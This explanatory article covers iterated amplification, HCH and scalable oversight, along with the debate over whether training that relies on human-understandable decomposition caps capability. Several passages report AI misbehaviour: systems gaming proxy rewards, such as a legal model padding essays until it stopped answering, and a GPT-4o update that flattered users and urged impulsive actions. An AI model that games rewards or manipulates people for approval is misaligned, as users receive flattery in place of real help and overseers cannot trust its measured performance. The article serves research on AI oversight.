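# Amplified human overseers and the capability limits of human-understandable reasoning

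## Why would a human overseer need amplifying?

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training artificial intelligence (AI) systems on tasks that people can neither do well nor judge reliably on their own. A person supervises the training with help from copies of the system being trained, and the help improves as the system does. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described the idea by 2016, and in 2018 he and two co-authors at OpenAI tested it on small algorithmic problems. Related methods include debate, in which two AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. Researchers call these methods scalable oversight or amplified oversight. Most of them depend on splitting hard reasoning into parts that a person can follow, and critics suspect that this makes the resulting systems less capable than less restricted training could.

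The *overseer* is the person who supplies the signal a system learns from, either by showing it what to do or by judging what it did.

### Where a training signal comes from

A machine-learning system improves by adjusting its internal parameters in response to a training signal, which measures how well it is doing. In supervised learning, the signal consists of correct answers, or labels, which the model learns to reproduce. In reinforcement learning, it is a numerical reward, which the model learns by trial and error to increase. The mathematics of both usually takes the signal as given, but Christiano and Dario Amodei stress in OpenAI's announcement *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) that in practice something has to produce it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), the research paper behind that announcement,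 sorts tasks by what can produce the signal.

For some tasks, an algorithm can check the results. A short program can score a game of Go or check whether a list of numbers is sorted, and it can do so millions of times with very little computation.

Other tasks have no such program, but people can do them or judge how well they are done. Nobody can write down a formula for good driving, but most people can recognise it. People can also label photographs or steer a robot through a movement for a model to copy. Chatbots get much of their training from human judgements, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model rates highly.

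Other tasks are "beyond human scale". Christiano and colleagues name economic policy, the advance of science, the security of a large computer network and the design of a transit system. One person cannot do these tasks or take in enough of the relevant facts to judge someone else's attempt. An overseer could in principle wait to see the results, but the long-term health of a transit system becomes clear so slowly that each data point would arrive after a ten-year delay. A model that needs thousands of examples cannot learn at that pace.

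Unaided people have trouble with much simpler work than this. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked paid raters to check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual raters matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%, while an AI fact-checker with a search engine reached 87.7%. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, made a broader comparison on 3,957 items, including spotting deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. Committees of three raters were right on 62.5% of them and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. The scores were close partly because the researchers kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. The people still contributed something, since the committee was right and the model wrong on 12.7% of the items. But an overseer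 who is wrong on more than a third of the items is a poor teacher for a model that does slightly better.

### Proxies and imitation

When the right signal is unavailable, developers usually use a proxy that is easy to measure and tends to go along with what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of using user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. The two may well rise together at first, but a system trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the ratings may end up maintaining fraudulent appearances or manipulating users into giving it high scores. This is an example of Goodhart's Law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

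Suppose that a proxy scores each output at its true value plus some error. Among ordinary outputs, the errors are small compared with the differences in value, so a higher score usually means a better output, and early training against the proxy helps. Hard optimisation searches an enormous range of outputs for the highest score, so it tends to select outputs with errors that greatly inflate their scores. Many of these outputs are unlike any on which the designers checked the proxy, and on such outputs, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), superficial correlates of quality dominate the score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect. As they optimised a model against an imperfect learned reward, its performance under a stronger, "gold-standard" reward eventually declined.

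A small experiment by Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, shows how far reward and accuracy can diverge. They trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it only for the number of citations, the density of legal jargon and the length of the answer. The reward rose steadily, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%, mostly because the model stopped giving answers. Its essays grew until they filled the space allowed, leaving no room for the answer line. The reward was a crude proxy with no term for correctness, and the model started at chance, so the result illustrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how quickly a carefully built reward would fail.

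The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, is closer to the satisfaction example. One of several changes OpenAI made was to add a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it three days after release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour. The model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Because several changes were made at once, the ratings can't be blamed for the whole failure, but it is roughly what the 2018 paper had described. The measurements that should have revealed the problem also partly measured whether people were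 pleased.

One could avoid the proxy by training the model to imitate a person. However, a model trained to predict what one expert would say scores best by saying exactly that, mistakes included, and a better answer counts as an error. Imitation may average out a few careless slips. The copy will also run faster than the expert, and in as many instances as the hardware allows, which matters a good deal for amplification. But because training doesn't reward the model for surpassing the expert, it ends up at roughly the expert's level of competence.

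People can often recognise a good solution that they could not have found, so it helps to have the person judge answers instead of supplying them. This stops helping when the person can no longer recognise which answers are better. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) calls this limit an "impenetrable ceiling", because an agent rewarded by human judges cannot discover better strategies that the judges fail to appreciate. It proposes taking rewards from the world instead, such as exam results, heart rates or measured levels of carbon dioxide. Its model case is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

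This is close to what the debate over amplification calls *end-to-end training*, in which developers optimise a whole system for its final results without constraining how it reaches them. The approach is clearly appealing in mathematics, where the checker is exact. In other fields, a measured outcome is likely to be another proxy. Silver and Sutton are aware of this and suggest that users' feedback could correct the reward as training proceeds. That seems workable when the consequences reach users soon and are noticeable to them. For a badly planned railway, the feedback would come too late, because passengers would notice the problems only after the city had built it.

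### Giving the overseer help

Amplification keeps a human as the source of the training signal and is meant to make that human a better source. Developers give the overseer AI assistants, train a new model on what the overseer and assistants produce together, then give the overseer copies of the new model and repeat the process.

Christiano gives the example of a question-answering system that replies "I don't know" when asked directly whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person with, say, twenty seconds can still get an answer by asking the system three simpler questions: how to quantify solubility (by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water), how much salt dissolves in a litre (about 360 grams), and how much sugar does (about two kilograms). The person then compares the two amounts and reports that sugar is roughly six times as soluble.

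The system already had every fact the answer needed but lacked a plan for putting them together, which the person supplied. *Amplification* means making a stronger system out of a weaker agent in this way, by letting a person (or the agent itself) consult many copies of that agent. An *amplified overseer* is the person and the assistants treated as one source of supervision. *Decomposition* is splitting a question into subquestions whose answers combine to answer the whole.

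An amplified overseer is slow because each answer takes a person's time and several runs of the model. Developers address this with *distillation*, in which they train a single fast model to reproduce what the amplified system does, so that it answers the solubility question at once. In the next round, the person uses copies of this model as assistants and can ask them harder subquestions. This way, the overseer can stay somewhat ahead of the model at each step, even after the model is more capable than the overseer working alone.

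Christiano and colleagues sketch how a person choosing between two designs for a transit system might break the decision into smaller questions. The person asks which design is more useful, which costs more and what risks each carries. To judge usefulness, the person asks which groups of passengers each design serves badly, how much traffic the bottlenecks can take and how often the service will fail. To compare costs, the person asks what similar projects elsewhere cost to build and maintain. At several points someone has to make a value judgement, such as whether immediate or distant expense matters more. The hope is that the model learns these judgements along with the facts, from how the person combines the answers.

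In the OpenAI announcement, Christiano and Amodei state the two assumptions behind this approach. A person who cannot do the whole task must be able to break any piece of it into smaller pieces, and to do the smallest pieces alone, such as judging whether one line in a computer's log file looks suspicious. The decomposition does not have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do ten per cent better than one copy, the group's answers can still serve as a training signal. But small pieces may not always be clear. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how relevant an experiment is to a larger conclusion, which experts may still disagree about however narrowly the question is framed.

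Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes up the same general remedy. It sets the standard that feedback on an output should be as good as if the human understood all the system's reasons for producing it and could reflect without limit. Its example is a contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that the contract does what the client wanted, but if a second AI system points to a flaw in a few lines, a person can judge those lines quickly.

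Whether assistance makes people better overseers depends on its form. Jain and colleagues got their best result, 91.3%, by accepting the AI fact-checker's verdict where its confidence was high and sending the remaining sentences to people, who saw only search results and quoted evidence. When people also saw the AI's explanations, labels and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. Shi and colleagues gave raters either three candidate answers or a task already split into subtasks, and the committees' overall accuracy hardly changed. On questions the model got wrong, however, their accuracy dropped from about 36% to between 20% and 22%. The comparison was observational, and on one dataset the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers. The result counts against careless assistance more than against decomposition. Still, a human with AI help is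 not automatically an amplified overseer, because the help can pass on the errors the human was there to catch. These schemes are still confined to research, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using such a protocol in production.

### What the method has to compete with

A safe training method does little good if developers choose a cheaper or more powerful one instead. *Competitiveness* is the usual term for how close a safer method comes to the cost and performance of the best unrestricted method. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) divides it into training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. *Training competitiveness* concerns the cost of building the system, and whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the method without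 losing that lead. *Performance competitiveness* concerns whether the finished system performs well enough to do the work people want from advanced AI.

A method can fail on either count alone. If amplification required enormous amounts of expert time, it might yield an excellent system that nobody could afford to train. The 2018 experiments, which used a hand-written program in place of the person, needed about twice as much computation per question as ordinary supervised learning, which a serious developer could probably accept. Amplification would also fail if training were cheap but the resulting model still could not plan the railway. Hubinger insists on both tests because safety is easy to achieve without them, for instance by doing nothing, which would leave the world as it would have been anyway.

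The main objection to amplification mostly concerns performance. If a person must be able to understand every part of the thinking, some thinking may be out of reach because no one can break it into such parts. Hubinger's example is the flash of insight, which a whole tree of people consulting one another might never reproduce.

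## How does iterated amplification train a model?

Developers would use a single model that has learned from a tree of people, rather than put the whole tree to work on every question. How far the model shares the tree's limits depends on how it learns. Christiano and colleagues describe a full procedure in their 2018 paper.

### The training loop

H is the human expert, X is the model in training, and Amplifyᴴ(X) is the composite of H and several copies of X working on one problem. In the paper, X only answers questions. As in the salt-and-sugar example, H asks X a fixed number of subquestions, one after another, and then answers the original question Q. X then learns to predict the composite's answer from Q alone. Hubinger calls this version *imitative amplification* because the model learns by imitating an amplified copy of itself.

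Taken literally, this would need a person's time for every training example, and X needs millions of examples. The researchers therefore add H′, a second model that learns to predict what H would do: which subquestion H would ask next, and what H would conclude from the subanswers. H′ never has to solve a whole problem, so it should need far less data than X. Four processes run at the same time:

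1. The system draws a question and H answers it with X's help. The system stores the transcript, which consists of the question, each subquestion with X's reply, and H's final answer.
2. H′ trains on these transcripts to predict H's decisions.
3. The system draws many more questions, and H′ takes H's place in answering them with X's help. Each run yields a question paired with an answer.
4. X trains on these pairs by ordinary supervised learning, as if the answers were true labels.

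H has to supply transcripts throughout training, not just at the start, and H′ has to keep learning from them. The subanswers come from X, which changes as it trains, so H′ keeps receiving kinds of subanswers that H has not yet responded to. Most early subanswers are useless because X starts out answering at random.

X first learns to answer the questions that H can answer without help. Once X can do this, the composite can use X's answers to handle slightly harder questions. The composite remains a little more capable than X because it consists of H coordinating copies of X, so each improvement in X also improves the composite, and X can then learn from its better answers.

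Amplification and distillation are not separate rounds in practice. In a comment on the overview *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), Christiano says that the iteration takes exactly as long as the training run. The overview also explains that the system improves only while amplification adds more ability than distillation loses through imperfect copying.

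### One task by hand

One of the paper's tasks, computing powers of a permutation, is small enough to follow by hand. A permutation σ sends each element of a set to an element of the same set, with no two going to the same place. In this example, σ acts on the numbers 1 to 8, sending 1 to 3, 3 to 6, 6 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 5, 5 to 8, 8 to 4, and 4 back to 1. The power σᵏ(x) is where x ends up after k applications of σ.

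X receives the whole permutation as a list of facts and must answer a question such as "What is σ¹³(1)?" directly. H never sees the list. H can look up one application of σ at a time, always correctly, and knows one rule, which has an even and an odd case:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Since 13 is twice 6 plus 1, H asks X for σ⁶(1). If X has already learned sixth powers, it returns 8. H asks for σ⁶(8), gets 7, looks up σ(7) and answers 5. Counting thirteen steps along the chain from 1 also gives 5.

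X learned sixth powers in the same way, from a composite that applied the third power twice: σ³(1) is 2, and σ³(2) is 8. H can compute second and third powers without X, because they take at most three look-ups. After X has learned those, the composite can compute powers 4 to 7. Each time X learns the new powers, the composite can go further, to 15, then 31, and finally 63, roughly doubling the highest power it can compute.

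Errors on lower powers carry over to higher ones. If X is right about sixth powers 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, the composite gets two correct answers from X only about 90% of the time. X then does slightly worse than the composite because it imitates it imperfectly. Christiano and colleagues observed this ordering in their training runs. The losses need not accumulate, though, because X keeps improving at the lower powers, which makes the labels for the higher ones more accurate.

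The training questions must also cover the subquestions that H asks. In this example, if they covered only powers from 32 to 63, X would never learn sixth powers, and its answers to H's subquestions would be noise. The researchers avoided this by drawing small and large powers in a suitable mix. For a realistic task, the designer would have to ensure this coverage without a formula that lists the subquestions in advance.

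### Five tasks without a human

Christiano and colleagues ran the procedure on five algorithmic tasks, with a hand-coded algorithm serving as H. They compared the results with those of a model trained on the true answers by supervised learning. Problem sizes started at 8 and increased, up to 64, whenever X predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Queries to H |
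|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powers | Where does x end up after k applications? | Apply half the power twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable whose definition refers to other variables? | Look up the definition, then evaluate the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all six-bit strings that fit a pattern? | Fill the first open place with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
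| Union find | What label does the tree containing x carry? | Find a vertex on the way to the label and ask about that vertex | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a directed graph? | Find the first vertex on the path, ask for the distance from there and add 1 | 24,000 |

X learned all five tasks about as well as the supervised comparison model, with at worst a modest slowdown. The supervised model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while X needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to H. Only the expert's share of the work shrank, since X still trained on an enormous number of answers generated by the composite of H′ and X. Christiano and colleagues expect something similar to hold for realistic tasks because splitting a problem is easier than solving it, but they also expect H′ to need many more examples there, and perhaps a high-quality language model. Such models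 were scarce in 2018 and are common now, so that requirement is easier to meet.

To produce each answer, the system calls X and H′ between three and ten times. X then trains on the resulting question-answer pair about ten times before discarding it. Generating a pair therefore takes roughly as much computation as training on it, which is why the computation per question doubles. The elapsed time stayed the same because a second machine generated the pairs in parallel.

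In the shortest-path task, H compares candidate answers instead of breaking the problem into smaller ones. To find the first vertex on the way from x to y, H asks X that same question. H then gets a second suggestion, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of x, checks that both are adjacent to x, and uses X's distance estimates to choose between them. H can do this without knowing how to find the path. This matters for the debate about capability limits because an overseer may be able to improve an answer by comparing it with another, even if they can't explain how to find it.

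OpenAI described the goal as matching supervised learning with less information. The experiment could hardly have shown amplification surpassing it, because the supervised model was trained on the true answers. It tested whether removing those answers would make training unstable or require much more computation, and found neither problem on these tasks.

The paper acknowledges several limits of its experiments. They used a program that splits permutation problems perfectly, which doesn't show that people can split interesting real problems, or that a model could learn the messier ways in which people would do it. The tasks also had known solutions, unlike the questions the method is meant for. X learned by copying answers, although the paper suggests that many important applications would probably use the composite to define a reward for X to maximise instead.

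### Training without a score

The loop closely resembles *expert iteration*, a method for training game-playing programs. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) applied it to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. The slow expert was a tree search that simulated 10,000 games before each move, and the fast apprentice was a neural network that learned to choose the same moves without searching. With enough training, the network played about as well as the search it imitated, winning 87 of 162 games against it. The researchers then used this distilled network to steer the search towards promising moves, which improved the search far more than extra computation did. The steered search beat the original in 97% of games, while doubling the original's simulations had produced a win rate of only 56%.

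AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, works on the same principle. Its network looks at a position and produces move probabilities **p** and a forecast *v* of the result. A tree search guided by both returns better move probabilities **π**, and the finished game has a result *z* of −1, 0 or +1. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe it, training reduces the quantity

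l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the network's forecast of the game's result towards the actual result, which the rules of the game determine. The middle term performs the distillation, pulling the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. AlphaZero started from random play and, after training, lost none of 100 games to Stockfish, then a champion chess program.

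Iterated amplification has a counterpart to the middle term but not to the first, since no rule assigns +1 to an answer about a transit system. The standard for a good answer comes only from how H chooses subquestions and combines the replies. In the permutation task the doubling rule sets that standard, and if the researchers had coded it wrongly, X would have learned the wrong function just as readily. When H is a human, value judgements enter training in the same way.

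Christiano compared AlphaGo Zero with amplification before the experiments, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). Both methods train a fast policy to reach the decisions of a slower process, built from that same policy, without running it. Both aim for a fixed point, where the slower process no longer changes the policy's decisions. He thought that a search maximising some simple goal in the real world would not keep a system's aims in line with its user's, but that letting a well-meaning system think for longer might. A commenter, Charlie Steiner, objected that a simulated game of Go ends in a win for one side even when both play at random, so the program always gets some outside information, whereas a model consulting its own copies does not. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for doing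 the experiments.

The experiments partly answer Steiner, but they relied on look-ups that always returned the truth and on an H that never made a mistake in combining answers. Both would be less reliable if a person were handling a question about transport policy. Christiano and colleagues also concede that human decomposition is unnecessary where an external measure of quality exists, because an AI could search for whatever predictor works best. Amplification is for the remaining questions, and its competitiveness depends partly on how many there are.

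### What the finished model keeps

After training, X answers in one pass, without decomposing the question into subquestions, and nothing in the procedure forces it to work the way H did. For example, a model that has learned to compute σ⁵⁰(x) may use its own method, without halving. If training goes well, X approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of H would say (in the idealised limit, HCH) without repeating the team's steps.

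Christiano and colleagues think it is important that X can learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole, because splitting an interesting problem into independent pieces is often much less efficient. According to OpenAI's announcement, piecing together the answers to its five toy tasks by hand takes exponential effort. Because X can learn shortcuts, slow human reasoning during training does not make the finished model equally slow. X can also represent the problem in ways that H would not recognise. But X still learns from the composite's answers, so the shortcuts help it give those answers faster, and training does not reward it for better ones.

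The same freedom weakens the safety case, because a person may have followed each step behind the training answers and still not know how X reaches them. Another commenter on Christiano's post, Ofer, thought that making distillation safe was the hardest part of the scheme, and expected any form of supervised learning that developers could trust to fall well behind unrestricted supervised learning. Ofer gave only a 5% chance that OpenAI could build an advanced system with a narrow, safe version of the method in at most twice the time an unrestricted version would take. This is one person's guess, but if it is right, making training safe could reduce the model's capability even if the decomposition were perfect.

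### Later versions of the loop

OpenAI wrote in 2018 that it had not yet used an actual person as H but planned to. Later work has instead mostly removed the person from the loop.

The closest descendant is SECToR, which Zhang and Parkes (2023) tested on addition in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*. A language model first learned from script-generated examples to add numbers of up to six digits in two ways, either by giving the sum at once or by adding the last digits and leaving a problem one digit shorter. After that, the model generated its own training data. Given a longer sum, it removed one digit at a time for five steps, guessed the rest directly after each step, and took a majority vote of the five results. It did this for both *a* + *b* and *b* + *a*, and discarded the example if the two answers differed. The next version of the model learned to give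 the surviving answers at once.

After 22 rounds, a model with 582 million parameters could add numbers of up to 29 digits with at least 98% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 52% at 32 digits and to zero from 35 digits. Training stopped because of what Zhang and Parkes call error avalanching, in which each version learns the mistakes of the last and adds its own. The 2018 experiments were protected against this because a faultless H kept supplying fresh transcripts to the end, which SECToR lacked. The survey *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024) cites SECToR when it suggests that the loop could start without much human oversight. Addition is an easy test of that suggestion, because one rule splits every problem and the model had already learned that rule from the script.

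A loop of this kind can sometimes work without decomposition. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, had a small model answer sums one digit longer than any it had trained on, trained it on its own answers, and repeated this. With the digits written in reverse order, the model progressed from 16-digit to 100-digit sums almost without error. The same procedure failed on multiplication and mazes until the researchers filtered the answers by length or majority vote. Zhang and Parkes's model did badly on longer sums when it answered directly, so splitting the problems clearly helped there. But some of the improvement in a self-training loop can come from a model's ordinary ability to generalize slightly beyond its training examples.

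Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) introduced language models of 3 to 70 billion parameters trained by "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", which the company calls an alignment strategy not limited by the overseer's intelligence. Amplification here means that the model reasons at length, checks its answers and tries several times, and distillation trains it to do as well with less computation. In Christiano's scheme, a person coordinated the copies of the model, and that person was the source of the goal and much of the reason to expect safe behaviour. Deep Cogito's method has no such person, so Christiano's safety argument does not apply to it.

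The recipe may well work as a way of gaining capability. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) describes a 671-billion-parameter model that matched the latest version of DeepSeek's R1 with reasoning 60% shorter, as one would expect if it had learned to reach some of the results of its own deliberation directly. It is hard to tell how much the loop contributed. The European Open Source AI Index reports that the follow-up release, v2.1, has no training code in its repository and no peer-reviewed paper, and that DeepSeek made its base model.

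Self-training can improve a model quickly and then stop helping. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model's average score on four sets of competition mathematics problems rose from 21% to 66% in 30 training steps and was 65% after 50. Its answers also grew to more than four times their original length, so much of the improvement may have come from learning to write out more reasoning. In the 2018 scheme, by contrast, distillation was meant to make that reasoning unnecessary.

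The writer gwern, whom Willison (2025) quotes, saw a similar cycle in OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Each problem o1 solves can become a training example for its successor, with the dead ends removed. This method requires knowing which attempts reached the right answer, so it is closer to AlphaZero than to amplification.

Other researchers keep the decomposition in the finished system. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a model can open a separate workspace for a subproblem, solve it there and pass back only the answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies the same design. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes an eight-billion-parameter model trained on transcripts from a much larger one. Its developers focused on teaching it when to delegate because they hypothesized that the subquestions are ordinary requests and that coordinating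 them is the hard part. H′ has nearly the same job in the 2018 paper, but here there is no X that learns from the results. A person can read the subquestions such a system generates, but the system has to generate them again at every use, and their number can grow in proportion to the length of the document.

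## Why might such a system hit a capability ceiling?

A model that learns by copying an amplified overseer gets no reward for giving better answers than the overseer does. Repeating the process improves the overseer, but if that improvement levels off somewhere, the model's ability levels off there too. Critics suspect that it would level off below what end-to-end training can reach. Their argument has four premises:

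1. Training pushes the model towards the answers of the amplified overseer.
2. As amplification repeats, those answers converge on the answers of HCH, an idealised tree of people.
3. The model therefore never learns to do what HCH cannot do.
4. End-to-end training has no such limit.

The argument also depends on an unlisted premise, that some useful ability lies beyond HCH. If none does, all four listed premises could be true and the ceiling would still be harmless.

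### The idealised tree

HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) defines it by imagining a person, Hugh, with a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by the non-profit Ought, gives a finite version, in which the person and the copies can make at most *n* calls in total. Removing this cap gives HCH.

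The tree is useful only if Hugh uses it sensibly. If he passes every question on unchanged, the tree grows forever and nobody answers the question. Suppose instead that he has to prove a theorem and asks for three lemmas that would make the proof easy. The copies who receive them ask for smaller lemmas in turn, until some copies receive lemmas they can prove alone and send the proofs back up the tree.

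Christiano argued in 2016 that repeated amplification leads to something very like HCH. Let H be the person, and let a policy be any rule that turns inputs into outputs. Amplifying a policy A produces A⁺, which is H with access to A. The sequence starts from ∅, a policy that does nothing, so ∅⁺ is H working alone. Then ∅⁺⁺ is H with access to ∅⁺, so it too consists only of H, used several times. The same is true of every later round. Under some mild assumptions, the sequence approaches a fixed point, Ω, which further amplification does not change. No computer could run Ω, but its definition is short, and the whole procedure cannot do anything that Ω cannot do.

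The definition of HCH may have more than one fixed point. A commenter on Christiano's post imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. If every copy gives this answer, every copy also receives it, which satisfies the definition. Christiano agreed that the definition allows such solutions unless the chain of subquestions eventually ends, and that excluding them would take extra work. This gap in the second premise does little to reduce concern about a ceiling, because a system that reached the wrong fixed point would presumably be less capable than HCH at its best.

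The first premise is also only approximately true. Hubinger points out that imitative amplification reaches HCH only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, so any real system will fall short of it. He adds that a model might become stronger than its overseer if it finds a much more compact way of doing what the overseer does, and he thinks some compression like this is necessary for the method to be practical to run. Compression would let the model surpass its overseer in a given round, but it gives no reason to expect the model to surpass HCH.

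The learning algorithm sets a second limit. Suppose an algorithm P predicts what a person would say after consulting P's own predictions. The resulting system can't be more capable than P, and it may be less capable. Christiano, who invented the method, wrote that he did not know whether such systems would be as capable as their underlying algorithms. He suspected that a system trained by prediction probably would not be, while one trained by reinforcement learning to earn a person's approval probably would.

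### Thinking for as long as you like

A system that improves through repeated training can reach a fixed point, where it stops improving, while its capability is still low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this with an example from Go in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018, with replies by Christiano). In the example, a neural network plays somewhat better the longer it runs on a position. Developers train a second network to jump straight to the state that the first one reaches after 100 steps. They then run the first network from that state for another 200 steps, train the second network on the result, and continue.

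By assumption, the original network eventually stops improving no matter how long it runs, so the amplified version does too. The network has no external measure of whether its moves are getting better, only its own evaluation, which eventually stops changing. AlphaGo avoids this problem because the rules of Go determine who won. Yudkowsky concludes that amplification works only if the system being amplified could already become very smart given unlimited time.

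Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long, but did not consider this a strong objection. He thought that people, even people who each have only a short time, will eventually converge to "good enough answers to the questions we face". This is a reasonable position, but "good enough" is a different standard from competitiveness. If two companies are designing microchips and one has an AI system whose answers are good enough, the other may still win with a system whose answers are better.

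Yudkowsky thought the difficulty was less serious for some versions of the scheme. He thought a civilisation of long-lived copies of Paul Christiano could achieve a great deal. But as he understood the plan, each simulated person would work for only one day, because developers could not collect enough training examples if each took a month. He doubted that any number of such people could match one person with a long life. Whether they could depends on how far understanding can be spread across a group.

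Even a ceiling set by long human thought could be far above what any person can do now. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, illustrated this to a questioner named Issa with a simplified model in which each round of amplification doubles the thinking time. The system starts as Shah thinking for one day, and after *t* rounds it gives the answers Shah would give after 2ᵗ days. At first it is better than Issa on the culture of Berkeley and worse on the culture of Wikipedia. After 13 rounds, it has the equivalent of 8,192 days of thought, or more than 22 years. That is about as long as Issa had been alive, so one might hope that it could match Issa at everything while keeping its lead where it started ahead.

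In the real scheme, a tree of people has to stand in for those 22 years. This suits some problems well, such as choosing where to live, where one copy of a person could check how safe a neighbourhood is, another could look up its prices, and copies higher in the tree could compare the reports. Shah's account relies on the *factored cognition* hypothesis, that people can do hard thinking in general by splitting it into small subtasks, each solved without knowing the rest. It also assumes that enough explicit reasoning can reproduce what a person does by intuition. The account explains how a system could overtake one person, which is much easier than overtaking the best system that unrestricted training could produce.

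### Reachability and obstructions

Christiano's 2016 work also gives a way of stating exactly what a ceiling would be. Let 𝒜 be the class of policies that developers can run efficiently, such as all those that a ten-layer neural network can implement. Write A ⪰ B if we would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation that might arise in practice. A policy C is *reachable* from A if one of two conditions holds:

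- A⁺ ⪰ C, or
- some policy B in 𝒜 is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B.

A chain of efficient policies leads from A to C, and amplifying each policy gives a result at least as good as the next policy in the chain. The requirement that every policy in the chain belong to 𝒜 corresponds to distillation. In Christiano's illustration, A takes one second to run and the amplification process has a day, enough to run A 86,400 times in a row, but the next policy in the chain must be fast again.

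An *obstruction* is a division of the set of policies 𝒜 into two parts, 𝓛 and 𝓗, such that amplifying a policy in 𝓛 never produces a policy as good as any in 𝓗. A system that starts in 𝓛 stays there through any number of rounds. If some policy is unreachable from the starting point, an obstruction must exist, because 𝓛 can contain the starting point and everything reachable from it, and 𝓗 can contain the rest.

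Each obstruction is specific to an amplification procedure, so a better procedure may remove it. Christiano wanted researchers to look for obstructions and for procedures that overcome them, until they had a procedure that reached many policies and a proof that it could reach no more. One reader pointed out that a worse policy may sometimes give better results when amplified than a better policy would, so a chain of policies can lead to a target without anyone knowing which ones to choose along the way. In that case, a policy that counts as reachable may not be reachable in practice.

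His example of an obstruction is a person whose brain encodes a random function *f*, which assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits. The only way to find the value of *f* for a string is to give the person that string, one bit per second, and ask. Each round of amplification lasts N seconds.

In that time, the person can take in at most N bits, so the person's contribution depends only on the values of *f* for strings up to that length. Let 𝓛 be the set of policies that someone could build from those values alone. If the assistants are in 𝓛, they and the person use only those values, so the amplified system is also in 𝓛. But because *f* is random, these values give no information about its value on any string of N + 1 bits.

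For example, if N is 3, the system can learn *f* for all 14 strings of one, two or three bits, but it can only guess for the 16 strings of four bits. Adding a thousand copies of the person or another round of amplification doesn't help, because each copy still stops after three seconds. Giving each copy one more second would reveal all 16 values. The length of a single uninterrupted session sets the limit, regardless of the total amount of work.

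Whether this loss matters depends on what *f* contains. If *f* contains arbitrary random bits, the loss doesn't matter, because other random bits would do just as well. But it might contain details of the person's values. Christiano thought the loss would be tolerable even then, because an AI system could still know that people want to avoid anything terrible, stay in control of the system, and keep it from falling behind its competitors. It could learn the finer details later. A commenter was more worried, because a fast system with a crude idea of what people find terrible might do something terrible before anyone could correct it.

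Christiano worries most about the case where *f* contains information about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions. A system without that information could lose to a competitor that has it.

People may be able to use some skills only on the kinds of input they practised with. In a comment on Yudkowsky's critique, Christiano considers a person who has learned a task in this way. If the people in the tree see only small inputs, amplification cannot recover the skill. Christiano credits this argument to Wei Dai and accepts it, but he thinks the system could relearn the skill from data, as the person once did. For him, the important question is whether HCH would still reach arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour if the person had never practised the task.

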